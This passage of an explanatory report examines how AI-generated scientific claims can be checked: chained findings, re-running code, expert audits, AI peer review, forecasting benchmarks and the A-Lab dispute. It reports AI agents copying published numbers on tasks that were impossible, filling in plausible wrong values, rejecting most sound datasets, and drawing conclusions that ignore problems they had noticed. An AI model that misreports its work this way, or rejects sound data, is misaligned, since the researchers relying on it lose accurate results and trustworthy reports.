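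Stricter instructions did not solve the problem. When Liu and colleagues told Gemini 3.0 Flash to list every part of a claim and accept the claim only if every part had support, the model rejected more compound false claims but also more true ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also tended to reject claims, even without stricter instructions. It rejected 83% of the compound false claims about charts but accepted only 53% of the true claims.

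These results also show how splitting a claim can go wrong. If a program divides the claim about blood pressure into "it fell in men" and "it fell in women", both parts pass and the program never checks the false comparison. The comparison has to be an atomic claim too, which a script can check by subtraction.

### How errors accumulate along a chain

Suppose that a conclusion follows from ten findings, each with a 95% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

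0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60.

If each of the ten findings in a chain has a 0.05 probability of being wrong, the probability that at least one is wrong can't exceed 10 × 0.05 = 0.50, however the errors are related. The probability that all ten are right is therefore at least 0.50. In 100 such chains, each finding would be wrong in five. If no two findings are wrong in the same chain, 50 chains contain an error. If all ten are wrong in the same five chains, the other 95 are free of errors.

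If each finding in a chain of ten is 99.5% reliable, the whole chain has at least a 95% chance of being right, however the errors depend on one another. Few published findings in biology or medicine are close to that reliable. Adding steps to an argument can make it look more thorough while making it less likely that every step is right.

The conclusion may still be true if a link fails, so its probability can be higher than 0.60. If it is true in 20% of the cases where a link is wrong, its probability is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.68. Fish oil, for example, could prevent Raynaud's attacks even if thick blood has nothing to do with them. According to the 1989 trial report, fish oil's fatty acids also help blood vessels respond to a shortage of blood, which is another reason to expect a benefit.

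### Why statistical support does not chain

The calculation above assumes that the conclusion follows if every link is right. But many links in medicine are only claims that one thing makes another more likely, and two such links can both be right and still lead to a false conclusion.

Consider 100 people, of whom 50 have B and 50 have C. Forty of them have both, and ten people have A:

| Group | People | People with A |
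|---|---|---|
| B and C | 40 | 0 |
| B without C | 10 | 9 |
| C without B | 10 | 0 |
| Neither | 40 | 1 |

Nine of the ten people with A have B, so A raises the chance of B from 50% in the whole group to 90%. Of the 50 people with B, 40 have C, so B raises the chance of C from 50% to 80%. Yet nobody with A has C. A program that checked the two links separately would find strong support for both.

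To calculate the chance of C among people with A, we need another assumption, for example that A makes no further difference to C once we know whether a person has B. Since 20% of the people without B have C, the chance would then be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. This assumption is completely false for the people in the table.

The counterexample in the table is possible because A is rare. Only ten people have B without C, but all nine people who have both A and B can be among them. If 18 people had both A and B, at least eight of them would also have C. Such chains are therefore especially risky for small or unusual groups, such as patients with a rare disease. Chaining strong correlations can fail in a similar way. If A and B have a correlation of 0.7, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C can still be slightly negative.

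Doctors have made this mistake with the heart drugs encainide and flecainide. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are linked to a higher risk of death, and the drugs suppress them, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. In 1989, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that more patients died on these drugs than on a placebo. The gene report's prediction about drug D rests on the same kind of assumption, that changing a gene linked with disease X will improve patients' health.

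Chaining findings is safe when the links have no exceptions. If everyone with A has B and everyone with B has C, then everyone with A has C. The chain is unnecessary if an existing dataset records both A and C for the same people, because an analyst can compare them directly.

### Conditions and unreliable findings

Even a finding that seems to have no exceptions usually applies only under certain conditions. In the earlier example, we inferred that an enzyme that stops working above 60 °C will not work in an industrial process at 75 °C. This inference fails if researchers measured the limit in free enzyme dissolved in water, but the factory attaches the enzyme to solid beads, which can make it more resistant to heat. A chain supports its conclusion only under conditions that all its findings share. If one finding applies to mice and another to human volunteers on ten times the dose, the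 chain may not apply to either group.

*SciTrue* (Tan, Li and Gahegan, 2026) describes a program that records such conditions. For each source it retrieves, the program labels the support as full or conditional, lists limits such as a small sample or a study in mice, and marks whether a sentence reports the paper's main finding or only background. Annotators examined about 300 uses of sources by each of three systems. They judged that SciTrue handled context and assumptions correctly 95.3% of the time, compared with 54.8% for a version of GPT-4o with web search. SciTrue also runs on GPT-4o, so the difference probably comes from its procedure and its restriction to academic papers. The evaluation did not test whether SciTrue's verdicts were true, and a list of conditions helps only if someone compares the conditions of one link with those of the next.

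A chain can also fail because a finding is wrong, even if the cited paper reports it. Suppose a program reads a paper correctly 95% of the time and 80% of the findings it reads are right. A link then has about a 76% chance of being both read correctly and right, and three independent links have about a 44% chance. To improve these odds, a supervisor can look for replications of the findings the conclusion depends on. Two papers that analyse the same patients don't count as replications of each other, since an error in the original data would affect both.

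### "Nobody has tested this"

AI systems often justify a proposal by claiming that nobody has tried it. Such claims are hard to support, because papers seldom list the experiments their authors did not do. For example, Case 04 in Wang and colleagues' audit of AI research systems involved a system that was designing neural networks to solve physical equations. The system stated that earlier studies had not separately tested whether one component, a set of functions derived from the equation and its boundary conditions, was sufficient.

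The auditors had the abstracts of four related papers, but none of the abstracts established which experiments the researchers had carried out. Both the automatic audit and the human reviewers therefore labelled the claim unverifiable. An abstract may not mention every test of a method, and a test it omits could be in the full text, an appendix or a different paper.

A narrower claim, such as "These four papers report no such test," would be easier to check, because a reader can settle it by reading the papers and their appendices. A search can refute the broader claim but can't fully establish it, and the same is true of the gene report's claim of novelty. Whether an idea is new enough to matter is a separate question for experts.

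The closed-world rule can cause this error if a program applies it to the opposite claim, "someone has tested this." If the program finds no evidence for that claim, it is right not to accept it. But it hasn't shown that the claim is false, so it can't conclude that nobody has tested the idea.

Wang and colleagues also measured how often an answer was missing because the search was limited. Their first audit, which had a fixed budget, left 198 records unverifiable across four systems. An AI model with web access then re-examined these records. It found support for 135 and a mismatch in 35, and left 28 unresolved. The new labels may contain errors, since people who later reviewed 20 automatic labels changed six of them, mostly after finding further records. Still, the result suggests that "not enough information" is often a reason to search further before asking for a new experiment.

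### Withholding claims that rest on unreliable data

A system can also hold back a claim when the data behind it are too unreliable. In *VerifiedLab*, Yao, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose this for research on perovskite solar cells, which absorb light with a layer of specially structured crystals. An AI model read 10,258 papers and filled in 97 fields about the best device in each, including its layers, manufacture, efficiency and stability. Two AI judges then checked every field, and their verdicts determined a reliability score for each of seven categories of data.

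The model usually extracted details correctly when a paper stated them in one place, such as its title or a device's efficiency. Stability data were the least reliable. Each stability test has its own temperature, humidity, light and duration, and papers often report these only in a figure or a supplement. When the model made a mistake, it usually wrote a plausible wrong value instead of leaving the field blank. For example, it might assign one device's test temperature to another device. Such errors are particularly harmful to a chain, because the argument depends on both facts being about the same device.

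VerifiedLab's AI agents can reach the literature only through these records. A gate admits categories whose reliability is above a threshold, and a critic removes any part of a claim that relies on an excluded category. Suppose an agent writes that a surface treatment makes solar cells more efficient and longer-lasting. The system could release the efficiency claim if the records support it, but it would withhold the lifetime claim.

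Yao and colleagues left the stability data out of their tests on the database. The remaining records reproduced known patterns, such as the fall in efficiency as cells get larger, and models trained on those records could partly predict the efficiency of devices reported later. These predictions did use data on how the materials were made, one of the two categories that Yao and colleagues consider weakest. The team of agents is only a design sketch with illustrative dialogue, so there is no evidence yet of how many false claims the gate would stop.

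Because the scores describe whole categories, not individual values, the gate would withhold even a correct stability figure and admit even an incorrect efficiency figure. One of the judges was the model that had filled in the records, so it may have scored its own work too leniently. When the gate withholds a claim, Yao and colleagues recommend sending the weakest fields to a person, who can read the stability figures in the original papers.

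## Re-running code and analyses on existing data

When the data and code behind a claim are public, a checker can re-run the code. A matching output shows only that this code, applied to this data, gives the reported number. In the report on gene G, a re-run can confirm the ratio of 1.8, but not that 1.8 is a fair summary of the data.

### Reproduction, robustness and interpretation

*Reproduction* means getting the same result from the same data and code. A result is *robust* if other reasonable analyses of the same data give a similar result. An *interpretation* is a conclusion someone draws from the result, for example that disease X makes gene G more active.

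Suppose, leaving age aside, that G has an activity of 1 in every healthy person and in 360 of the patients, and an activity of 9 in the other 40 patients. The patients' average is

(360 × 1 + 40 × 9) / 400 = 1.8,

and every re-run will give 1.8. An analyst who compares medians gets a ratio of 1, because the typical patient is no different from a healthy person. The claim that G is "on average 1.8 times as active" is still true. But a reader would probably conclude that the disease usually comes with a more active G, and for 90% of these patients that is false. A drug that blocks G might help only the other 10%. An analyst can discover all this from the existing data, but not by running the original script again.

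### How a reproducible number can mislead

Suppose a program has learned nothing useful about disease X and is right about half the time on new people. Its developer tests it on 100 people, but 40 of them are also in the training data, perhaps because the dataset lists some blood samples twice. The program has memorised those 40 answers and guesses the other 60, so on average it gets 40 + 30 = 70 right. This error is called *leakage*. Re-running the code on the same training and test data will reproduce the high score. To expose the error, a checker has to look for people who appear in both sets and remove them from the test, after which the score falls to about 50%.

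A developer can also get a misleading score without any leakage, by running a guessing program 100 times with different random seeds and publishing the best run. Each run has about a 2.8% chance of getting at least 60 of the 100 people right. The chance that at least one run does so is

1 − 0.972<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.94.

The published code and seed will reproduce the winning score exactly, even if it was the best of 100 runs by luck. To check for that, a checker needs either a record of the other 99 runs or a new set of people to test on. Ding and colleagues found that far fewer AI research systems release such records than release code.

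### How well AI agents re-run published analyses

Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave two coding agents the data and code of 54 social science papers, without titles or authors, and asked them to find 221 results, such as a particular coefficient. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the results right, and got every result right for 78.0% of the papers. For Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, the figures were 62.1% and 35.8%. Codex often failed before the analysis began, because a software package was missing or the code referred to a folder on the original author's computer.

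Alizadeh and colleagues excluded papers whose code did not work when they ran it themselves, so the percentages measure how well agents re-run materials that already work, not how often published results can be reproduced.

Ten of the 221 tasks were impossible because data or code were missing, and the correct response was to report that. Both agents did so every time when they had only the available data and code. When they also had the paper, Claude Code did so in 63.3% of attempts and Codex in 90.0%, because they sometimes copied the published number. A supervisor who wants an independent re-run should therefore not show the agent the expected answer.

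Alizadeh and colleagues then gave the agents the paper and told them to try "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and choose the results closest to the published ones. They report that success on the impossible tasks fell from 100% to 70% for Claude Code and from 90% to 60% for Codex. But Claude Code's 100% comes from the runs without the paper. With the paper but without this instruction, it scored 63.3%, so only Codex clearly did worse because of the instruction. The experiment also can't show whether agents would keep changing an analysis until it matched the paper, because on the other 211 tasks an honest run already gave the published result.

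*REPRO-Bench* (2025) sets a harder task. An agent receives one of 112 social science papers with its data and code, and has to judge how reproducible the main findings are. *PaperRepro* (2026), which describes a later system for the same task, gives the scale as 1 (irreproducible) to 4 (fully reproducible), with the middle scores for findings that reproduce despite problems such as code errors. The best agent in the original study chose the right score for 36.6% of papers, compared with 25% for random guessing. Ma cites this result as evidence that automatic checking is weak. Claude Code's 93.4% doesn't refute this, because Claude Code only had to obtain numbers from working code, not judge whether the code contained errors.

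### The expert evaluation of Kosmos

Kosmos is an AI system from the company Edison Scientific that takes a dataset and a research objective, works for up to 12 hours, and writes reports in which every statement cites either code or a paper. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three reports that they considered representative and asked scientists to mark each one as supported or refuted. The scientists did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. Overall, they supported 79.4% of the statements, but the rate depended on the type:

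| Type of statement | What the scientist did | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Analysed the same data with new code | 85.5% |
| Literature review | Looked for support in published papers | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | Judged whether the statement followed from the reported results, taking those results as correct | 57.9% |

This tested the data analysis more strictly than a re-run would have. One refuted statement was that a group of fats correlated very strongly with the molecule carnosine in the brains of mice. The scientist found only a weak, non-significant correlation and concluded that Kosmos had mixed up the values of some mice. If the mix-up was in the code, re-running it would have reproduced the strong correlation.

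In mice whose bodies had cooled, polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one type of membrane lipid, compared with 30.0% in mice kept warm. Kosmos interpreted the difference as an adaptation to cold that could help preserve the membranes. The scientist accepted the numbers but refuted the interpretation, pointing out that untreated mice were in between, at 30.6%, and that such a small change might not affect the membranes. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos often confuses statistical significance with scientific importance.

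The percentages are consistent with 47 of 55 data statements, 23 of 28 literature statements and 11 of 19 interpretations. With only 19 interpretations, the true rate could plausibly be between 36% and 77%. The study may also slightly overstate Kosmos's accuracy. When a scientist was unsure because a statement was unclear, the researchers clarified it and asked again, but an ordinary reader has only the original wording.

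These differences support sorting statements by type, even within one report. An agent can repeat the data analyses with its own code and look up the literature, while an expert judges the interpretations. Interpretations also need more caution than a 57.9% accuracy rate would warrant, because the scientists assumed that the underlying results were correct. If an interpretation depends on one data statement and their errors are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.855 × 0.579, or about 50%.

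### Correct answers with the wrong explanation

An interpretation can be wrong even when the result holds up on new data. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) gave AI agents a simulation of a light detector in ice and asked them to find a way to distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons, by the arrival times of their light.

A muon travels in a straight line and emits light at a fixed angle, so the part of its path that directs light at the detector produces a sharp first burst. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. A good measure is therefore

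*f* = (photons that arrive within 1 nanosecond of the first) / (all photons detected).

When the particle passes 10 metres from the detector, *f* averages 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

Eulig ran 20 trials with Claude Opus 4.6, five for each of four prompts, and eight with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, one for each model and prompt. The table counts the trials in which an agent reached a correct result but defended it with an explanation that its own data contradicted:

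| Prompt | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| A: the question and the simulation | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| B: also five required steps, including a challenge to the agent's own conclusions | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| C: the formula for *f* and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| D: background information containing one false claim | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

All five Claude agents given prompt C used *f* correctly, but none given prompt A chose it as their main measure. Prompt B did not really solve the problem either, because four of the five agents given it abandoned timing and used the number of photons or a statistical classifier, without offering an explanation that could be wrong.

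The three Claude agents that failed with prompt A all made the mistake of counting photons in the first 20–25% of each event's own time range instead of in a fixed 1-nanosecond window. At 10 metres, the fraction of photons in that part of the range was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. This clear difference also passes a test on held-out data at that distance. The agents explained it by saying that an electron's compact shower produces a sharper first burst, but the opposite is true.

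A single late photon can greatly increase the fraction of photons that falls in the first quarter of the time range. If ten photons arrive at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 nanoseconds, the first quarter contains three of them, or 30%. If one more arrives at 99 nanoseconds, the first quarter lasts almost 25 nanoseconds and contains ten of the 11, or 91%, even though the first ten arrived at the same times as before. Electrons produced about eight times as many photons as muons at close range, so their events were more likely to include a very late one. At 25 metres, where both particles produced only about four photons per event, the fraction was 0.51 for both.

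Eulig exposed the error by calculating *f* on the agents' own data, which showed that muons have the sharper first burst. This check works only if someone already knows the right measure. For the other four cases, Eulig used a check that needs only the agent's explanation. A checker uses the explanation to predict the result at a distance the agent did not use to justify it, then compares the prediction with the data. For example, one Gemini agent argued that the arrival times of electron light are always more spread out than those of muon light. That was true at 10 metres (5.7 nanoseconds for electrons, 4.7 for muons) but false at 20 metres (9.1 for electrons, 10.3 for muons).

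Together the two checks caught all seven cases, but Eulig designed them after identifying the cases, so this doesn't show how many new errors they would catch. Eulig was also the only person who classified the trials, and some of the classifications are debatable. For example, one of the three prompt A agents wrote that electrons "have a higher early fraction than muons", which is true of the fraction it had calculated. Eulig counts this as an error by reading it as a claim about the first burst of light.

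Eulig accepts that a good result on held-out data is enough, without the extra work of checking the explanation, when a rule will be used under the same conditions as the test. Someone who only needs to sort particles at 10 metres can use the agents' fraction without understanding it. But a scientific claim usually extends to untested conditions, where there are no held-out data, and a wrong explanation won't help predict where the rule will stop working.

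This is a good argument against testing under only one set of conditions, but a weaker argument against outcome tests in general. Eulig's check with a second distance is itself an outcome test, and the explanation helps by suggesting which distance to try. The agents in these trials already had the data for that check, but in other fields a checker may have to run a new experiment.

### Finding errors in full papers

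A re-run can't catch an error in the text around the code, so some checkers ask AI systems to read the whole paper. SPOT, a 2025 benchmark, collects papers with errors that led to a correction or retraction. The best system in the original study found 21.1% of the errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested newer systems on the 29 SPOT errors that involve equations or proofs in mathematics and computer science. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of these with a single request. Google's tool, which divides a paper into sections and uses more computing time on the difficult ones, found 89.7%.

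Some of the apparent progress since 2025 comes from looser grading, because Google's grader accepted any logically equivalent description of an error and the original grader was stricter. The difference between 55.2% and 89.7% is more reliable because the same grader produced both scores. Neither figure measures false alarms. When Google offered an earlier version of the tool to authors at two conferences, only 56% of respondents at one and 65% at the other called its feedback mostly or entirely factual.

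Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, inserted 357 errors into 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers and tested 12 AI reviewers. The two best were their own system, Skepthical, which runs code and reads the cited papers, and GPT-5.5 with long instructions but no tools. They found these shares of the errors:

| Type of error | Skepthical, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | Skepthical, machine learning | GPT-5.5, machine learning |
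|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 46.7% | 18.2% | 53.3% | 57.8% |
| Numbers | 80.0% | 79.5% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Mathematics | 73.8% | 75.6% | 77.8% | 91.1% |
| Other | 82.2% | 72.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| All | 70.6% | 61.3% | 76.7% | 81.1% |

Reading the cited papers helped a great deal with finding errors in astrophysics but not in machine learning, probably because the machine learning literature was already in the models' training data. Claude Code found 28.8% of the astrophysics errors when given a one-sentence request and 61.0% when given the long instructions. It wrote 21 scripts to check the papers with the long instructions and none with the short request.

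For most reviewers, fewer than 10% of objections to the original papers were clearly false. But among mathematical objections from the stronger systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. A supervisor who receives a mathematical objection should therefore have a person or algebra software check the equation before asking the author to change it.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by deleting information. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that all measures and exclusions were reported, and no system flagged that some might be unreported. Litvak notes a similar detection rate in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), where the best system found 71.6% of the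 errors inserted into papers from eight fields.

Litvak did not measure false alarms, and the systems that found more errors tended to make more comments. In one setting, GPT-5.5 made 704 comments and found 66 of the planted errors. Some of the other comments may have identified real faults in the original papers, but a person would have to read them all to find out.

### Sound data, defective data and unsuitable settings

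AI agents can also fail to accept sound data. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 203 tasks using public life-science data. Some datasets had a planted defect, such as contamination with RNA from other cells, while others were sound. Each model examined eight sound datasets under the same instructions as the defective ones. The models correctly accepted the data in only 19 of these 64 cases. Claude Opus 5 accepted five of its eight sound datasets, and GPT-6 Astra accepted only one.

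Astra nevertheless had the highest score for checking data. Only eight of the 79 data-checking tasks were sound controls, so an agent could reject nearly all of them and lose few points. Such an agent would be much less useful to a supervisor whose data are mostly sound. If ten of 100 datasets are defective, and an agent flags all ten and about 70% of the other 90, then 63 of its 73 flags will be false. The agents may have been especially suspicious because they were asked to assess data quality, but a supervisor who asks an agent to look for defects gives it a similar task.

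Another set of tasks involved analyses that run without an error message but give a wrong result. In one, the agent had to find the regions of the genome that carry a certain chemical mark. This mark covers broad regions, but the software's default setting is meant for narrow peaks. With that setting, the program returns a list that looks complete, but it breaks the broad regions into fragments and underestimates how much of the genome they cover. To find the mistake, a checker has to know that the mark is broad or try the other setting.

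An agent may notice a problem without reflecting it in its conclusion. Huang and colleagues examined 425 cases in which a model had fully identified a problem with an analysis. In 126 of them (29.6%), the model received only half the marks for matching its conclusion to the reliability of the evidence. So if an agent warns that smoking might explain the higher activity of gene G, a supervisor should check whether its final report still attributes the difference to the disease.

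## Claims that need a new experiment

Re-running an analysis can't show whether drug D helps patients with disease X if nobody with the disease has taken it. Someone has to give the drug to patients and see whether it helps.

### A test for open claims

An empirical claim is open if two accounts fit everything observed so far but predict different results for an observation that nobody has made. For example, high activity of gene G might help cause disease X, or the disease might make G more active. Either would explain why G is 1.8 times as active in patients. But blocking G with a drug should help patients if G helps cause the disease, and not if its high activity is only an effect of the disease.

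The test also helps a supervisor to choose an experiment. By Bayes' rule, a new result changes the odds between two accounts as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(result | first account) / P(result | second account).

Measuring G in another 400 patients would hardly change the odds, because both accounts predict high activity and the fraction is close to 1. Suppose a trial of drug D has a 60% chance of showing an improvement if G helps to cause the disease, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. An improvement would then multiply the odds by 12.

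Applying the test takes some judgement, because anyone can invent a rival account. "Drug D works until 2030 and then stops" fits any trial data from before 2030 as well as "Drug D works" does, but no funder would pay to rule it out. A rival account leaves a claim open in practice only if there is reason to take it seriously, and experts can disagree about whether there is.

### Stellar parallax

The observation that settles a claim can take a very long time to make. In the third century BC, Aristarchus of Samos proposed that the Earth travels round the Sun. If it does, a nearby star should shift slightly against more distant ones over the year, just as a finger held at arm's length shifts against the wall when you look at it with one eye and then the other. Nobody could see this shift, called stellar parallax, so either the Earth was at rest or the stars were too far away for the shift to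 be visible. According to Archimedes, Aristarchus believed they were enormously far away.

If a star is *d* times as far from us as the Sun, its parallax (half the yearly shift) is about

*p* = 206,265 / *d* arcseconds,

where an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. The naked eye can't make out angles much smaller than 60 arcseconds, so it would miss the parallax of any star more than about 3,400 times as far away as the Sun. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel measured a parallax of about 0.31 arcseconds for the star 61 Cygni, which puts it roughly 660,000 times as far away. The observation had taken about 2,100 years. A brilliant astronomer in Aristarchus's time might have worked out that it needed a better instrument, but could not have deduced the distance to 61 Cygni from what people had seen.

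Most astronomers had accepted long before 1838 that the Earth moves. Isaac Newton's theory of gravity explained the planets' orbits on that assumption, and in the 1720s James Bradley found a different yearly motion of the stars that a stationary Earth could not easily explain. A supervisor who can't get the observation that would most obviously decide between two accounts should therefore ask whether they differ on anything easier to observe.

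### What else an experiment tests

Bradley had been looking for parallax. He saw the star Gamma Draconis move about 20 arcseconds to either side of its average position, but at the wrong times of year for parallax. He realised that the Earth's motion changes the direction from which starlight seems to arrive, much as vertical rain seems to slant towards someone running. An observer who checked only that the star moved, and not when, could have mistaken the movement for parallax, about a century before anyone detected stellar parallax, and got the star's distance badly wrong.

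An experiment always tests a claim together with assumptions about instruments and samples. If the result they jointly predict doesn't appear, at least one of them is wrong, but we can't determine which by logic alone. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in 1906, and it also applies to a laboratory test of drug D. If D fails to reduce inflammation in a dish of cells, the claim that it works may be false. The drug may instead have degraded in storage, or the cells may hardly use gene G.

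A bad assumption of this kind led Tycho Brahe, the best naked-eye observer of the sixteenth century, to conclude wrongly that the Earth does not orbit the Sun. He could measure positions to about an arcminute (60 arcseconds) and found no parallax. Ordinary stars also looked about an arcminute wide to him. If the Earth did orbit the Sun, a star that wide with a yearly shift too small for him to detect would have to be wider than the Earth's whole orbit, which he considered absurd. His geometry was right, but the eye and the atmosphere spread a star's light into a disc far larger than the star's true angular size.

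Scientists use controls to test such assumptions separately. In the test of drug D, they could treat some of the cells with a compound already known to block G. If that compound reduces inflammation and D doesn't, the cells probably aren't the reason D failed, although the sample of D still might be. Someone who wants to keep the claim can always blame another assumption, so the supervisor should write down before the experiment which results would count against the claim.

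### Can an AI system predict the result?

Experiments are slow and expensive, so it would help to know how often a model can predict their results from existing knowledge. *MATTER-OF-FACT* (Jansen, Hassan and Wang, 2025) tested this on 8,400 claims from 500 papers about superconductors, semiconductors, batteries and aerospace materials. A language model read each paper and wrote pairs of claims, one true and one false. The models under test then judged whether each claim was true. They could search only literature that appeared before the source paper.

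The models' accuracy ranged from 58% to 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored highest, after seeing 20 worked examples. It correctly judged 78% of qualitative claims, such as whether a treatment helps, but only 63% of claims that gave a specific number. Letting models search the earlier literature changed their scores by at most two percentage points compared with worked examples alone. Letting them write and run a short simulation lowered all three models' scores, though they had only one attempt and ten minutes for each simulation.

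A materials scientist agreed with the label for 93 of 100 claims, and for 99 after seeing the explanations. The scientist had the source paper, so this agreement shows that the labels are accurate, not that anyone could have predicted the results, though Jansen and colleagues take it to suggest that nearly all the claims are solvable. Claude scored 100% on a sample of claims when it too had the paper. Most of the gap between 72% and 100% therefore comes from having to predict a result instead of reading it.

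*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, published in May 2026, describes a broader test called CUSP. It turns 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into four kinds of question. GPT-5.4, generally the strongest of the six models tested, had these results on advances from after its training data ended:

| Question | GPT-5.4 | For comparison |
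|---|---|---|
| Will this result appear by a given date? | 49.1% correct | 50% by guessing, 57% by always answering "no" |
| Which of four approaches will succeed? | 79.2% correct | 25% by guessing |
| How could someone solve this problem? | 5.0 out of 10 | – |
| When will the result appear? | 6.5 months too late (median) | 4 to 26 months too late across all six models |

GPT-5.4 was good at recognising a promising approach but no better than chance at predicting whether a result would appear. When it had to propose its own approaches, graders rated them fairly feasible but gave them only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to what the researchers had done.

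The yes-or-no questions, however, test whether a model can forecast what researchers will publish, which is different from judging whether a claim is true. One question was whether, by December 2025, a method would show that a certain type of opioid strengthens pain relief in mice without increasing the effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered no, partly on the grounds that such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by then. A model could give that answer while still judging that such a drug would work. GPT-5.4 also did only about one percentage point better on advances from before its training cutoff, which its training data could have included, than on later ones, so these questions may be hard for reasons other than the future being unknown.

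The late dates are also partly due to how CUSP chose its events. If an advance is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2025 to 2029, the most sensible single forecast is 2027. But CUSP could include the advance only if it arrived by March 2026, so a 2027 forecast would always look late.

People did better than GPT-4o in a small comparison on 100 advances in AI. Given the same background material, they answered 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. But they took part after many of the advances had happened, and may have half-remembered some despite being told to skip any they recognised. GPT-4o was also an old model by then, so we can't tell from these results how people would do against the best current systems.

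The two tests give different impressions partly because their false claims were created differently. Jansen and colleagues told a model to write claims that were "clearly false or infeasible", while CUSP's false claims were real results altered in ways meant to stay plausible. Hypotheses that scientists or AI systems seriously propose are probably more like CUSP's, so a supervisor shouldn't expect 72% accuracy on a list of real proposals.

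### When a forecast can choose the experiments

Even a mediocre forecast can save many experiments. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 hypotheses are true and that a model accepts 60% of the true ones and rejects 82% of the false ones, as OpenAI's o4-mini did on Matter-of-Fact when it could search the literature. The model would pass 6 true hypotheses and about 178 false ones, so the laboratory would run about 184 experiments instead of 1,000. The same number of experiments chosen at random would find about two true hypotheses. Jansen and colleagues similarly estimate that a filter could find 60% of the true hypotheses at a fifth of the cost.

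The same calculation shows that the forecast can't replace the experiments, because only about 3% of the hypotheses that pass are true. The forecast also rejects four of the ten true hypotheses. These may be the most valuable, since Jansen and colleagues point out that the most important results are often surprising. A supervisor could find out by testing a random sample of the rejected hypotheses, but only about one in 200 is true, so this would take hundreds of experiments.

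Protein design suits this approach well. A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target, often as a first step towards a drug. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude designed binders for 15 targets and succeeded for 14. Depending on the setup, 22–35% of the individual designs worked, compared with a typical 10–15%. Two outside laboratories tested the designs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

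If each design has a 25% chance of working and the outcomes are independent, ten designs give a 94% chance of at least one success. If each has a 12% chance, that falls to 72%. A project needs only one good binder, and a failed design wastes only a test, so better predictions are useful even though most designs still fail. Prescribing drug D because a model predicts it will work is different, because a mistake would harm patients, as happened when doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide based on a reasonable forecast.

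### The A-Lab dispute

An experiment can't settle a claim if a competing explanation predicts the same result. This was the main problem with A-Lab, a robotic laboratory. Li cites its "43 new materials" as a claim that went further than its evidence.

Nathan Szymanski and colleagues at Berkeley described A-Lab in *Nature* in November 2023. They started with compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. Software proposed recipes based on published ones, and robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured how the products scattered X-rays. Other software identified the products from the X-ray patterns and suggested a new recipe if the target was missing. They reported that A-Lab had made 41 "novel compounds" out of 58 targets in 17 days.

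In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the results for 43 products and concluded that none was a new material. Some of the automatic fits to the X-ray patterns were poor, and in other cases a known compound fitted the pattern at least as well as the claimed new one.

The most common problem concerned the arrangement of atoms. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, for example, have the same crystal structure and can mix in any proportion. A calculation may predict a compound in which magnesium and nickel occupy separate positions in a regular pattern. In a real powder, the two metals may be scattered at random over the same positions, and the powder is then a mixture that chemists already know. The X-ray pattern of the regular arrangement often differs from that of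 the random one only by a few weak extra peaks. A measurement too coarse to show those peaks can't distinguish the new compound from the known mixture. Leeman and colleagues estimated that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered materials of this kind.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better than the software had, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. *Nature* later published a correction. The corrected paper reports 36 compounds from 57 targets, and its title has "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

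The correction lowered the success rate for making targets only from 71% to 63%, so the claim that robots can carry out this work largely held up. But it removed the claim of novelty from the paper's title. To support that claim, someone would have had to rule out disordered versions of each compound, which databases may list under a different formula. A supervisor who reads that an AI system "confirmed" a discovery in the laboratory should ask which other explanations the measurement could have ruled out.

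### A growing queue of hypotheses

Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month and its scientists propose eight. If AI doubles the proposals to 16 but experiments take as long as before, the backlog grows by six a month, and by more if AI proposes ideas even faster.

A laboratory can shorten its queue of experiments by first removing hypotheses that published findings or existing data can settle. The rest still need experiments. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and funders is how to validate AI-generated ideas.

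### Which parts of Anthropic's enzyme finding have been tested

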